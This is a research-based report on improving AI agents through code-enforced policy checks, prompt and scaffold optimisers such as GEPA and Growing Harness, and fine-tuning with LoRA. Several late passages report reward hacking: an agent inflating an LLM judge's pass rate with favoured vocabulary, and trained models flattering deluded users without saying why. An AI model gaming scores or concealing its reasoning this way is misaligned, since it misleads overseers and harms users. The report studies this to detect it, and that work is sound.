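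Yu and colleagues found the payment error by replaying the rule on old conversations that had ended well. It would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in them. After they filtered out defective rules, the share of changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% in retail. The airline agent also made a third as many changes, and retail success stayed about the same. The insurer could replay each new check on last month's correctly decided cases before switching it on.

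Each check needs its own audit, because an overall gain can hide a bad check. Reddy and colleagues used four checks. The cancellation check was right all 161 times it blocked a call and produced almost all of the gain, while another was right only 5% of the time.

Checks also need maintenance whenever the policy changes. When Zhang and colleagues had the model translate the same airline policy again with their original settings, the new checks blocked 10 of the 49 correct changes. The insurer revises its policies every week, so it has to test its checks every week too.

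Rigid workflows also fail on cases that nobody foresaw. For example, a newborn who needs an urgent operation may not be on the parents' plan yet. An experienced reviewer would ask how the plan covers newborns, but a workflow that requires a successful eligibility lookup would stop at the first step. The workflow should pass such cases to a person instead of rejecting them, and staff should regularly check whether the same kind of case keeps arriving.

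### What code cannot recognise

Code can check that a clinician signed a denial and that the quoted clause is in the current policy, but not whether the patient's notes show that physiotherapy has failed. If the agent ticks a box marked "conservative treatment failed", a check on the form will pass whether or not the notes support it.

Checks are safer when they take facts from the records instead of the agent's statements, as the checks in LEANGUARD and NOMOS do. A program can count physiotherapy sessions this way, but it can't check a judgement that isn't recorded in any field. Even when code blocked every rule breach it could check for, 35% of Qwen3-235B's airline runs contained a wrong change, such as a booking change that the rules allowed but that used the wrong flights.

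Checks on tool calls also miss harmful text in the agent's replies. In LEANGUARD, attacks whose harm was in the reply text succeeded 30.2% of the time with the checks and 41.0% without them. A program can test that the insurer's letter gives a listed reason, but it would still accept a letter that followed the reason with a misleading explanation.

A developer might have a model make the judgement and then enforce its answer in code. Zhang and colleagues tried this on a benchmark in which the agent had to recognise from a short story when a task was due. Qwen3.6-35B scored 55% with a strict block based on a model's reading of the story, and 63% with no help. The program often blocked correct choices because the model had misread the story. For the same reason, the insurer should send disputed medical judgements to a clinician and keep strict blocks for facts.

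### Moving routine decisions into code

Code can also take over decisions that the model would otherwise make at every step. A plain tool-calling agent decides anew in each task how to refine a search, whether it has made progress and when to stop. *Grow the Harness, Not the Context* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns such repeated decisions into code, without changing the model's weights, using a method called Growing Harness. Like several other methods, it uses failed runs to improve a scaffold, but it starts with a program that can call the model and the tools and has no strategy for using them.

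The method works in six steps:

1. The current program attempts new training tasks until it has a batch of failures (eight for search tasks, four for web tasks).
2. For each failure, the system records every function that ran, every model and tool call, and every error. This narrows the search for the fault to the functions that took part.
3. A stronger model reads the program, these records and the evaluator's feedback, and writes one new version to repair the whole batch. It can change only the main function and functions that ran in the failed tasks, though it can add new ones. It can alter or add ten functions at most, and must not write in answers to particular tasks.
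4. The new version attempts the failed tasks again. Those it solves leave the batch, and the others stay for up to five repair attempts.
5. After a set number of successful repairs (one for search, eight for web), the program attempts 50 held-out tasks. If its success rate is at least as high as the last accepted version's, it becomes the accepted version. Otherwise, the system restores the last accepted version and undoes every repair since.
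6. The cycle repeats until the 200 training tasks run out. The final program then faces 50 new tasks.

The paper's pseudocode discards any version that repairs too few failures. This is slightly stricter than the rule in the text, which lets small repairs build up until there are enough to test.

Repairing several failures together favours general fixes over special cases, and testing on held-out tasks shows whether a repair has broken something that worked. In single, shorter runs on search tasks, the full method reached 36% success, compared with 28% when it repaired one failure at a time, 22% without the held-out test and 18% without the function records. Without the held-out test, success on those tasks rose to 30% and then fell to 16%.

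The researchers compared the finished programs with a plain tool-calling agent on two benchmarks. BrowseComp-Plus requires searching a fixed document collection, and the WebArena-Verified tasks involve shopping, Reddit and map websites. The program stopped every agent after 50 model calls or 30 minutes. The table shows success rates, with model calls per task in brackets.

| Benchmark and model size | Plain agent | Grown program |
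|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus, 120 billion parameters | 40.0% (32.7) | 49.3% (6.0) |
| BrowseComp-Plus, 20 billion | 40.0% (24.8) | 39.3% (6.0) |
| BrowseComp-Plus, 4 billion | 12.0% (29.6) | 29.3% (5.5) |
| WebArena-Verified, 120 billion | 30.0% (26.3) | 45.3% (3.8) |
| WebArena-Verified, 20 billion | 12.7% (22.3) | 44.7% (1.8) |
| WebArena-Verified, 4 billion | 6.7% (37.8) | 45.3% (5.4) |

Model calls fell by 76% to 92%, and the cost of running the agent fell by 74% to 99%, not counting the cost of the repairs. The finished web program has separate code for different kinds of task on the three sites and uses a general browsing loop for the rest. Its success rate stayed near 45% at every model size, even with a model 30 times larger, probably because the code handled most of the work. The search program relies more on the model to read and combine evidence, and there the largest model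 did 20 points better than the smallest.

With only 50 test tasks, most margins of error are 12 or 13 points either way. This leaves the largest model's gains uncertain, though the smaller models' gains on the web tasks are clear. The researchers ran each test three times but report only averages, so we can't tell how often the programs solved the same task in all three runs. The training and test tasks also used the same websites. If a site changed its pages, the code written for the old ones might fail until it was repaired again, as the insurer's code might if a hospital changed its record format.

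## Improving the scaffold automatically from failed runs

Growing Harness uses a model to study batches of failed runs and repair the agent's code, and keeps the repairs that pass a test. The same approach can improve the rest of a scaffold, including its instructions, rules and tool descriptions. As in reinforcement learning, the agent learns from its own scored attempts, but its weights stay fixed.

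A failed run contains far more information than its score. Suppose the insurer's agent wrongly denies a knee operation because it mistook the date a doctor prescribed physiotherapy for the date the physiotherapy ended. Reinforcement learning uses only the run's score of zero, so it needs many more attempts to find out which habits lead to failure. A model that reads the trajectory can spot the misreading and write the instruction "use the date of the last session attended" after a single failure.

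### How GEPA rewrites instructions

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, is a widely used prompt optimiser, a program that rewrites an agent's instructions and keeps the versions that score better. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, split the practice tasks into a feedback set, which the optimiser learns from, and a validation set, which it uses only to compare versions. It then works as follows:

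1. The agent attempts every validation task with its starting instructions. These instructions are the first candidate in a pool.
2. GEPA picks a candidate and runs the agent with it on a small batch of feedback tasks. It records each step, the score and any comment from the marking program, such as an error message or a list of unmet requirements.
3. A model reads the instructions, the runs and the comments, works out what in the instructions led to the failures, and writes a new version. If the agent uses several prompts, GEPA changes one at a time.
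4. The agent attempts the same batch with the new version. If the average score doesn't rise, GEPA discards that version.
5. A version that passes joins the pool, and the agent attempts every validation task with it.
6. The cycle repeats from step 2 until the allotted runs are used up. GEPA returns the candidate with the best validation average.

The choice in step 2 matters most. Suppose version A of the insurer's instructions gets 80 of 100 validation cases right, and version B gets 70, including five rare-cancer cases that A gets wrong. An optimiser that always edited the highest-scoring version would lose whatever in B helped with the rare cancers. GEPA keeps both because each is best on some cases, and it edits A slightly more often because A is best on more of them. It drops a version only if another does at least as well on every case and better on some.

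Agrawal and colleagues tested this rule on four tasks. It raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when the optimiser always edited the top candidate and 5.1 when it kept only the top four.

The resulting instructions can be much more detailed than the originals. One agent answered questions by searching twice, and the prompt for its second search began as a single line naming the inputs and the output. GEPA expanded this prompt to explain that the first search usually covers only one part of the question, and that the second should target the missing part instead of rephrasing the question.

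### GEPA against reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a popular form of reinforcement learning that makes several attempts at each question and adjusts the model's weights to favour the attempts that score above the group's average. Both methods started from Qwen3 8B, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters. The table shows scores on held-out test questions. GRPO used 24,000 runs on every task.

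| Task | Original model | Reinforcement learning | GEPA | GEPA's runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (using an outside model without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
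| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA averaged about 55 and reinforcement learning about 49, a difference the paper's summary reports as a 6% gain. Nearly all of the gain comes from HotpotQA and HoVer, where the agent has to search for documents. On the other four tasks, GEPA's average lead was less than one point. Reinforcement learning scored six points higher on AIME, a difference of fewer than two of the 30 problems.

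The paper's other headline figure, up to 35 times fewer runs than reinforcement learning, comes from IFBench. GEPA found its best instructions after 678 runs but used 3,593 in total. Reinforcement learning ended up scoring below the original model. Counting all the runs each method used, GEPA needed between 3 and 13 times fewer.

The study therefore shows that rewriting instructions can beat one reinforcement-learning method on a small model with a fairly small training budget. Agrawal and colleagues note that recent projects have used up to hundreds of thousands of runs. Their results were similar whether they trained a LoRA adapter or all the weights, but they tried no other reinforcement-learning method. The agents also started from very simple prompts, so some of GEPA's gain may come from adding instructions that a competent developer would have written anyway. The insurer would learn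 more from a comparison that started with instructions its own reviewers had worked on.

The study measured average success, not pass^k, but an optimiser can target either. The insurer could count a case as passed only if the agent gets it right on all four attempts, but each evaluation would then take four times as many runs.

### Where rewriting instructions stalls

Other researchers have since found tasks on which GEPA doesn't help. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, found that it improved a four-billion-parameter model on IFBench but not on AIME. So did their own optimiser, which trained a model to write prompts. Their explanation starts from the scores that an optimiser compares. Suppose it tries N versions of the instructions, M times each, on one question, and version n has a true success rate of pₙ. The expected variance of the measured scores is then:

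average of (pₙ − p̄)² + (N − 1)/N × average of pₙ(1 − pₙ)/M

Here p̄ is the average success rate. The first term comes from real differences between the versions, and the second comes from luck. On IFBench the first term was larger, so the optimiser could distinguish good instructions from bad ones, but on AIME the second was larger.

Testing prompts on more questions reduces the effect of luck, but it can also shrink the real differences between prompts, because instructions that help with one mathematics problem may hurt with another. Training a prompt on all 30 AIME problems from 2024 produced no improvement. When Gao and colleagues trained on only the two problems whose results depended most on the instructions, the resulting prompt also improved results on other reasoning tests.

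*Optimizing GEPA for production*, by Decagon, which sells customer-service agents, reports a similar pattern. Between 20 and 100 examples worked best, and 500 made the results worse. But the basic set-up allowed only about 150 model calls, which would be too few to score 500 examples even once. The insurer could try optimising the instructions for one kind of request at a time, such as knee surgery, since the same advice is more likely to help across similar cases.

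Sometimes the optimiser finds no improvement. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) aimed to make Qwen3 8B endorse users' actions about as often as people do. Its main method trained the weights, but it also tested GEPA with 1,000 training prompts and about 8,000 scoring calls. GEPA never found a better instruction than the original. GEPA's score compared each answer with a single person's response, which is probably a noisy signal.

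*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) also found that weight training reached higher scores. It compared GEPA with reinforcement learning on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model in three settings, and in two of them no prompt fully matched the trained model. Reinforcement learning needed 20 to 160 times as many model calls as GEPA. GEPA did better in at least one setting when the rewriting model could see the trained model's answers and scores. Part of what the trained model had learned could therefore be put into words, but GEPA hadn't found it without that information.

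Another approach is to train the model that writes the instructions. In *RLPE*, Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) showed a nine-billion-parameter model ten attempts by gpt-oss-20b, had it write a prompt, and rewarded it according to how well gpt-oss-20b did with that prompt. The trained model's prompts raised gpt-oss-20b to 51.6% on a set of puzzles and 27.5% on a set of hard reasoning problems, higher than it scored with prompts from GEPA, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. On a planning test, gpt-oss-20b scored 46.6% with the trained model's prompts, compared with 50.8% with GEPA's and 58.1% with Claude Opus 5's. Sayana, Todi and Jash (2026) also train a small model to write prompts for a larger one whose weights stay fixed.

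When Singhal and colleagues had each model revise its own prompts again after seeing new attempts, almost none gained more than three points. The exception was the small model before training, whose first prompts for the planning test were poor.

Newer optimisers also beat GEPA with the same model weights. *AdaGEPA* (2026) changes how the optimiser selects feedback for the rewriting model. With half as many runs as standard GEPA, it scored 7.7 points higher on new customer conversations about familiar services and 5.2 points higher on unfamiliar ones. When one optimiser stops improving, better instructions may therefore still be possible.

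### Learning rules from failed tool calls

GEPA produces one set of instructions for every task. Gao, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *RIMRULE*, instead build a library of short rules and give the agent only the relevant ones. Their system has four steps:

1. The agent attempts training tasks without any rules, and the system keeps the failures.
2. A model compares each failed run with the correct one, finds the first real mistake and writes an if–then rule to prevent it. The rule survives only if the agent does better on that task when it has the rule.
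3. The system removes or broadens rules, as long as each change lowers a combined cost for the length of the library and the failures it leaves uncorrected.
4. For a new task, the system selects rules by the tools available and their similarity to the request, and puts them in the prompt.

The cost in step 3 follows a principle called minimum description length, which favors the shortest explanation that still fits the data:

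cost = α × total length of the rules − [k log(k/n) + (n − k) log(1 − k/n)]

Here n is the number of failures, k is the number that the rules correct, and α sets the penalty for length. The second part is equally low when the rules correct none or all of the failures, and highest when they correct half. Extra corrections therefore improve the score only once the library fixes more than half of the failures. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a useless library could score well, but say this never happens in practice because the search starts from rules that already work.

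| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | Without rules | With all proposed rules | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolHop (questions that need several tool calls), familiar tools | 26.5% | 27.6% | 31.1% |
| ToolHop, unseen tools | 35.1% | 42.1% | 43.1% |
| BFCL (choosing and calling tools), familiar tools | 50.1% | 54.8% | 56.6% |
| BFCL, unseen tools | 45.0% | 47.6% | 48.5% |

Pruning cut the ToolHop library from 72 rules to 67 and the BFCL library from 151 to 121, and accuracy rose both times. The rules also helped with tools that were absent from the training tasks, which suggests they describe general mistakes. Rules learned from Llama 3.2's failures helped some stronger models too, although GPT-4o's score on ToolHop fell from 58.1% to 57.4%.

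The method needs a correct run to compare with each failure. The insurer has past decisions, but unless it recorded which documents its reviewers opened and in what order, it would have to reconstruct the steps.

### Growing a playbook

ACE, or *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), keeps a growing list of separate notes called a playbook. One model attempts the task, a second draws lessons from the attempt, and a third turns the lessons into small additions to the list. ACE beat strong alternatives by 10.6% on agent tasks and 8.6% on finance tasks.

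ACE adds notes one at a time because rewriting them all at once can erase most of them. In one of the ACE paper's tests, a model that rewrote its notes after every task had 18,282 tokens of notes and 66.7% accuracy. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model reached without notes. IBM's agents also lost most of the gain from their guidelines when a model condensed 191 of them into 12.

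It's less clear whether the optimiser can learn to write better notes over time. *The Limits of Prompt Based Self Improvement in Language Model Agents*, a thesis from Carnegie Mellon University, tested two versions of ACE in which the optimiser kept its own memory from task to task. The agent saw each AppWorld task only once, as it would in real work. Neither version reliably beat its ACE-style counterpart.

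### Rewriting the whole program

An optimiser can also edit the scaffold's code, which lets it make larger improvements but also break more. In Meta-Harness, a 2026 system, a coding agent writes each new version of the scaffold using a folder that holds the source code, scores and trajectories of every earlier version. *A Control System, a Dataset, and a Recipe* (Paul, 2026) reports that Meta-Harness scored 7.7 points higher than a leading context-management system on a text-classification test, with a quarter of the tokens. HyperAgents, from Meta, lets the program rewrite all of its own code, including the part that makes the changes. Paul objects that such searches are expensive and that their changes are hard to audit.

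Hao and colleagues cite an earlier system, ADAS, that spent about $500 to build one agent for a set of only 20 tasks. Their own system, ReCreate, reduces this cost by having an optimising agent study the failures instead of relying on scores alone. The agent looks up the relevant parts of each trajectory and decides whether to change the instructions, the order of steps, the tools or the memory. With GPT-5 mini, its scaffolds did better than human-designed ones and those of rival systems in all four fields tested.

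### Two studies of fixed and adapted instructions

Paul expected a scaffold that kept learning during use to beat one optimised once and then fixed. He defined six settings, such as prompt style, tool use and the number of steps allowed, which combine into 729 configurations. Two simple reinforcement-learning controllers, a bandit and REINFORCE, chose a configuration for each task and learned from the result without changing the model's weights. They were compared with a fixed prompt containing worked examples that the optimiser DSPy had selected by testing. The table shows success rates.

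| Task and model | Random settings | Fixed prompt | Bandit | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records, Claude Haiku | 64% | 96% | 60% | 62% |
| Customer records, Qwen2.5-7B | 56% | 56% | 64% | 68% |
| Coding, Claude Haiku | 94% | 88% | 93% | 95% |
| Coding, Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 88% | 72% | 76% |
| Document questions, Claude Haiku | 22% | 39% | 24% | 23% |
| Document questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 12% | 8% | 4% | 4% |

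Paul did not expect this result, and he concludes that the fixed prompt matched or beat the controllers everywhere. His figures show two exceptions, customer records with Qwen and coding with Claude Haiku. The fixed prompt's lead was largest on customer records with Haiku, where it also used less than half as many tokens. The controllers did no better there than random settings, and increasing the attempts per run from 60 to 300 raised their scores only to between 61% and 65%.

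The controllers had too few attempts to try more than a fraction of the 729 configurations, whereas DSPy searched among examples that were already plausible. The study was also small, with 40 tasks per domain and a total cost of $7.62. If the fixed prompt's examples came from the tasks Paul used to measure success, they would also exaggerate its lead. For the insurer, the lesson is to optimise the instructions offline first and let the agent adjust them during live work only if its changes improve on the offline version.

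Fixed instructions may still need to differ between models. *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (Nambiar, December 2026) reports that, on a banking benchmark, different models were prone to different failures under the same prompt. Nambiar adapted the instructions to each model and, in one configuration, sent difficult situations to a larger model. He measured success at three levels of spending, on tasks held back from the tuning. The 7% covers the cost of running the models but not the developers' time, and the method works only if the company using it can tell successful runs from failed ones.

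### When a better score doesn't mean a better agent

An optimiser tries many versions and keeps the one with the best score, which may have scored highest by chance. Suppose it tests 20 versions of the insurer's instructions on 50 cases each, and the agent has the same 78% chance of success on every case with each version. The highest score will average about 88%, though that version is no better than the others. This is a form of overfitting, in which a scaffold does better on the tasks used to choose it than on new ones. Reliably distinguishing a true success rate of 80% from one of 78% takes about 6,500 cases per version, if each version is tested on its own sample.

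The usual protection is to test the final version on cases not used in the search. The insurer could use each month's new requests once its reviewers have decided them. If it resumes the search after seeing the result, it needs new cases for the next test.

The search can also guard against overfitting. ReCreate proposes a change for each failed task, then combines the proposals and keeps only the patterns they share. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), an agent runs the search, checks for overfitting and picks the final prompt from the whole search history instead of taking the top scorer. The agent beat GEPA on test questions in mathematics, document search and software engineering, with the same number of runs.

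Optimisers can also write details from particular tasks into general instructions. GEPA's prompt for the second search includes the sample query "Madeira archipelago population in 2011", which is harmless as an illustration. But an instruction to approve knee operations after two failed injections, based on one patient's case, would be wrong for patients under a different policy. RIMRULE has its model remove such details, and Growing Harness forbids answers to particular tasks. A reviewer at the insurer can also search each new version for names, dates and amounts before it goes live.

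An edit can also undo earlier gains. Agrawal and colleagues tried merging the best prompts from different candidates, which raised the HotpotQA score from 62.3 to 64.3 but lowered the IFBench score from 38.6 to 28.2, below the 36.9 the model scored before any optimisation. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) reports a case in which wrongly labelled examples led an optimiser to delete correct compliance rules. The insurer should therefore rerun previously solved cases after every edit and keep its legal rules in code that the optimiser can't change.

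All these methods depend on a trustworthy score. In another case that Wahi describes, a second model judged whether an agent's explanations matched the approved reasoning. After one edit to the prompt, the pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0% because the agent had adopted vocabulary that the judge scored highly. The agent was no more precise at identifying defects than before.

Testing can predict real performance when the scoring method is good. Gupta, Rossell and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* that their evaluations reliably predicted how changes would affect live customer service.

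When the score is flawed, the optimiser's instructions can reveal how the agent exploits it. Biddulph and Carroll tested this with deliberately flawed scores. In one setting, the score rewarded a model for agreeing with a user's delusion, but only if past conversations showed that the user trusted AI without question. Models trained by reinforcement learning learned this strategy, but their written reasoning rarely explained why they treated users differently. GEPA's prompts described the strategy openly. When a second model deleted those passages, the bad behaviour declined and the original model did better on the measure the researchers cared about.

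These tests made the exploits easier to detect. The researchers told the deleting model what to look for, and in most runs they asked the optimiser to find ways to exploit the score, because the models they used seemed reluctant to do so. The exploits were also simple enough to describe in a sentence or two.

Readable instructions can still have effects that are hard to predict. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find instructions that made GPT-5 mini fail at competition mathematics without contradicting the task. It found a prompt that mixed the usual request with facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. The success rate fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with the answer placeholder instead of a number.

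## How fine-tuning specialises a model and where it is worth the cost

On competition mathematics and on the Chinese criminal cases, reinforcement learning raised scores further than rewritten instructions or scaffold code could. But training costs more up front because it needs examples or a scoring program, computing time, and staff who can judge the result. People who recommend training usually say it is worth the money for private conventions, strict output formats, narrow calls that repeat thousands of times a day, and domains far from ordinary web text.

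### Three training objectives

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training changes the weights so that some continuations become more likely and others less.

In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies the continuation. For the insurer, the input x could be a doctor's request with the patient's records, and the output y the letter that a senior reviewer approved. Training lowers this quantity, called the loss:

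loss = −(1/n) × Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here n is the number of tokens in the letter, p is the probability the model gives to each token after reading the input and the tokens before it, and Σ adds up the logarithms for all n tokens. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.99 adds only 0.01. The training program works out how each weight affects the loss, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this with the next batch of letters. The loss depends on the reviewer's wording as much as on the decision, so a letter with the right decision in different words still counts as a poor match.

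Continued pretraining uses the same formula without separating input from output:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

The sum covers every token of the document. This teaches the model which words and patterns follow one another in the domain, but not how to respond to a request, so companies usually add another kind of training afterwards.

In reinforcement learning, the model's own attempts replace the supplied text, and each attempt gets a score R. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) uses a common form of the objective, which training tries to increase:

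objective = Σ (p_new / p_old) × (R − R̄)

R̄ is the average score of a group of attempts at the same problem. The fraction compares a token's probability under the current weights with its probability when the model wrote the attempt. Suppose the insurer's model decides one request four times and gets it right twice. The scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so R̄ is 0.5. Training makes every token in the two correct attempts more likely, including those in pointless steps, and every token in the two wrong attempts less likely. If all four attempts fail, R − R̄ is zero for each of them and the model learns nothing. Reinforcement learning therefore works only on tasks that the model already solves some of the time.

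The methods also differ in how much a model can learn from one example. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that a scored attempt provides about one bit of information, because the score is the only new information about the task. Ordinary text provides up to about one bit per token, so a 400-token letter could teach the model several hundred times as much as one scored attempt.

### LoRA in numbers

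Most of a model's weights are in large matrices (grids of numbers) that transform the data passing through each layer. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, form the small addition to each matrix W by multiplying two smaller matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it has 16.8 million entries. With a rank of 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they have 131,072 entries, 0.8% as many as W. A reduces the layer's 4,096 input numbers to 16, and B expands them back into 4,096, so the adapter (the pair of small matrices) can change the layer's output in only 16 independent ways. In practice, a constant scales the product BA. B starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly like the original until training begins.

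After training, a company can add BA to W once, and the model then runs as fast as before. Or it can keep the adapters separate, which saves storage if it has many. Hu and colleagues calculate that 100 specialised versions of GPT-3 would take up about 354 gigabytes as adapters, compared with 35 terabytes as complete models. One server can hold many adapters and switch between them, so the insurer could have one for letters and another for reading physiotherapy notes.

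LoRA needs about two-thirds as much computation as full fine-tuning. For each weight matrix W, full fine-tuning does one round of multiplications to run the model and two more to work out the corrections. LoRA replaces the round that corrects W with a much smaller one for A and B, the matrices it trains instead.

How well a small adapter works depends on how much it has to learn. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiments, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized supervised datasets but fell behind when the dataset held more information than the adapter could store. In reinforcement learning, it matched full training even at rank 1. The lab's example used 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each, which gives 320,000 bits at one bit per attempt. A rank-1 adapter for that model has three million parameters. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites a similar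 result for an older model that learned from human preferences.

Continued pretraining is harder for LoRA than instruction tuning. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) describes an experiment in which a seven-billion-parameter model learned from code and mathematics. Adapters of rank 16 and 64 did worse than full fine-tuning on both plain text and instruction examples. Rank 256 adapters matched full fine-tuning on instruction examples but still did worse on plain text. The insurer could therefore probably teach a letter style with a small adapter, but might have to train all the weights to teach the model the contents of a large archive.

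LoRA's results also depend on how it is set up. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA did worse when it adapted only the attention layers, as Hu and colleagues had done, and left out the layers that hold most of the weights. LoRA also needed a learning rate (the size of each weight change) about ten times that of full fine-tuning. A team that reuses its full fine-tuning settings could wrongly conclude that LoRA doesn't work.

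### Private conventions

C3 AI, an American software company, has its own language for describing data and business rules, and hardly any of it is on the public web. Delgoshaie, Vaddi and colleagues (2026), in *Why C3 AI Fine-Tunes Its Own Models*, tested models on 97 programming tasks from the company's work. Each task gave the model an empty function with a description, and automatic tests checked the code it wrote.

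| Set-up | Tasks passed | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with one search of the documentation | 11% | 1–2 seconds |
| The same models as agents, with skills and tools | 60–61% | about 2 minutes |
| C3 AI's trained 27-billion-parameter model | 74% | under 1 second |

C3 AI started from an open-weight model and continued its pretraining on the company's code. It then used reinforcement learning on questions that earlier versions had answered badly. Another model scored each answer against a list of criteria. Reinforcement learning raised the score on new questions from 65% to 83%. It also added six to eight points on programming tasks, which this stage hadn't covered. The team found it harder to define a correct answer than to choose a training algorithm.

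These are a vendor's own figures on its own test, and stronger general models have come out since. The trained model leads the agents by only about 13 tasks, and some of that lead could come from memorisation if the test functions resembled code from the pretraining stage. Most of the improvement over simple retrieval came from the scaffold, which took the untrained models from 11% to about 60%. The speed difference is much clearer. It matters to a programmer waiting for a suggestion, but it would matter much less to the insurer, which has 72 hours to answer an urgent request.

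Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To See is Not to Master*, ran a more controlled test. They used two recent Python libraries, ndonnx and numba-cuda, as stand-ins for private code because their models had probably never seen them. Three models with about seven or eight billion parameters generated their own training examples from the documentation. A program discarded examples that didn't run or failed automatic tests, and the researchers trained a rank-16 adapter for each model on the rest. The table shows the three models' average success rates on single attempts.

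| What the models had | ndonnx (169 tasks) | numba-cuda (187 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 19.9% | 11.6% |
| Documentation found by search | 19.7% | 10.5% |
| Exactly the right documentation | 40.3% | 18.7% |
| Training | 42.8% | 27.8% |
| Training and the right documentation | 49.5% | 31.5% |

Search didn't help because it found only 23% of the functions needed for the ndonnx tasks and 4% of those needed for the numba-cuda tasks. But even with the right documentation, models failed most tasks. In one case, a model read that a function accepts only a special type of array and that another function converts ordinary arrays into that type, but it still called the first function without converting its input.

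The set-up favoured training because the models could not run their code. An agent would have seen the error message, which named the missing type, and could have fixed the call. That may be why C3 AI's agents did so much better than its retrieval system. The test models were also small and are now old.

Training didn't make the models reliable either. After training, Qwen-7B solved 48% of ndonnx tasks on an average attempt and 63% at least once in five attempts. So even on tasks it could solve, it failed about a quarter or more of its attempts.

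In other comparisons, the result depends on whether the knowledge is private. *Automated Customization of LLMs for Enterprise Code Repositories Using Semantic Scopes* (2026) found that on two large private codebases, fine-tuned models completed code better than models that retrieved the same information. *Retrieval-Augmented Few-Shot Prompting Versus Fine-Tuning for Code Vulnerability Detection* (2025) tested the detection of security flaws, which models have read about in public sources. A model given retrieved examples instead of fine-tuning scored 61.5%, compared with 59.3% for a fine-tuned Gemini model, although a fine-tuned specialist code model beat both.

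### Strict output formats

PayPal checks transcripts of an automated debt-collection agent's conversations, and each check fills in 18 JSON fields. In *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models with Hybrid Post-Processing*, Manoharan, Nallusamy and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model on 219 examples, then tested it on 53 new transcripts.

All 53 outputs were valid JSON, and 44 (83%) contained no mistakes. This is impressive for so few examples, but valid output is a weak reason to train a model. Software can force valid JSON by blocking any token that would break the format, and a scaffold can reject a malformed answer and prompt the model again. Even after 53 valid outputs, the true rate of invalid JSON could still be as high as about 5.5%, or 110 of the insurer's 2,000 cases a day.

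The content of the fields is more worrying. One field marks whether the recorded outcome of the conversation was correct, and the model answered "Pass" for all 53 transcripts. It was right 48 times (90.6%) but missed all five errors that the check was supposed to find. The overall compliance verdict, which depends on this field, was also wrong in five transcripts.

Manoharan and colleagues blame the training examples, in which 67% of the outcomes were correct. A model can lower its loss by favouring the more common answer when it can't tell the cases apart. One remedy is to add near misses, inputs that look like a pass but should fail. *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) adds one for every difficult example and limits the most common answer to three times the frequency of any other. The PayPal data already met that limit, so balancing the answers would not have been enough.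 The insurer should measure how many wrongful approvals and wrongful denials the model catches, instead of relying on its overall accuracy.

PayPal's developers did add near misses for another field, which records whether the agent identified itself with an exact phrase. They wrote 20 examples such as "I am an automated Collections agent", which omits the required word "AI". The model scored 100% on this field, and the paper attributes this to the examples. But a rule in code also searches each transcript for the phrase and overrides the model's answer, so the score is weak evidence that the training worked.

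### Narrow calls that repeat

Many of an agent's calls are simple, such as sorting a request into one of four categories. In *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026) tested whether small models could handle such calls in a home-automation system that people use. They compared models running on their own computer with hosted models, which another company runs and charges for by use. The table shows the accuracy of their best all-round local model and the best hosted one.

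| Type of call | Gemma4 26B (local) | Claude Sonnet 5 (hosted) |
|---|---|---|
| Sort the request into one of four categories | 91.7% | 94.4% |
| Choose the type of home-automation task | 96.4% | 92.9% |
| Turn the request into device commands | 94.8% | 99.1% |
| Plan an automation with several steps | 88.0% | 84.0% |
| Write the code for it | 80.0% | 100.0% |

The hosted model's lead was statistically significant only in writing code, though it was probably also better at device commands. Those commands accounted for 81% of the hosted bill, because each call included a list of every device in the building.

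The researchers then ran the whole system with hosted models only for planning and writing code. The hosted bill fell 72%, from $2.47 to $0.70, and the system completed 39 of 43 requests with either arrangement. With no hosted models, it completed 35. One person judged the results at a single site, and the bill leaves out the cost of the local computer. Even so, most of the expensive calls were not the difficult ones.

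This study is often better evidence against fine-tuning than for it, because the researchers saved money without fine-tuning any of the models. They chose a suitable model for each type of call. For the insurer, a small model that hasn't been fine-tuned might sort requests and look up plans while a larger one judges the medical evidence.

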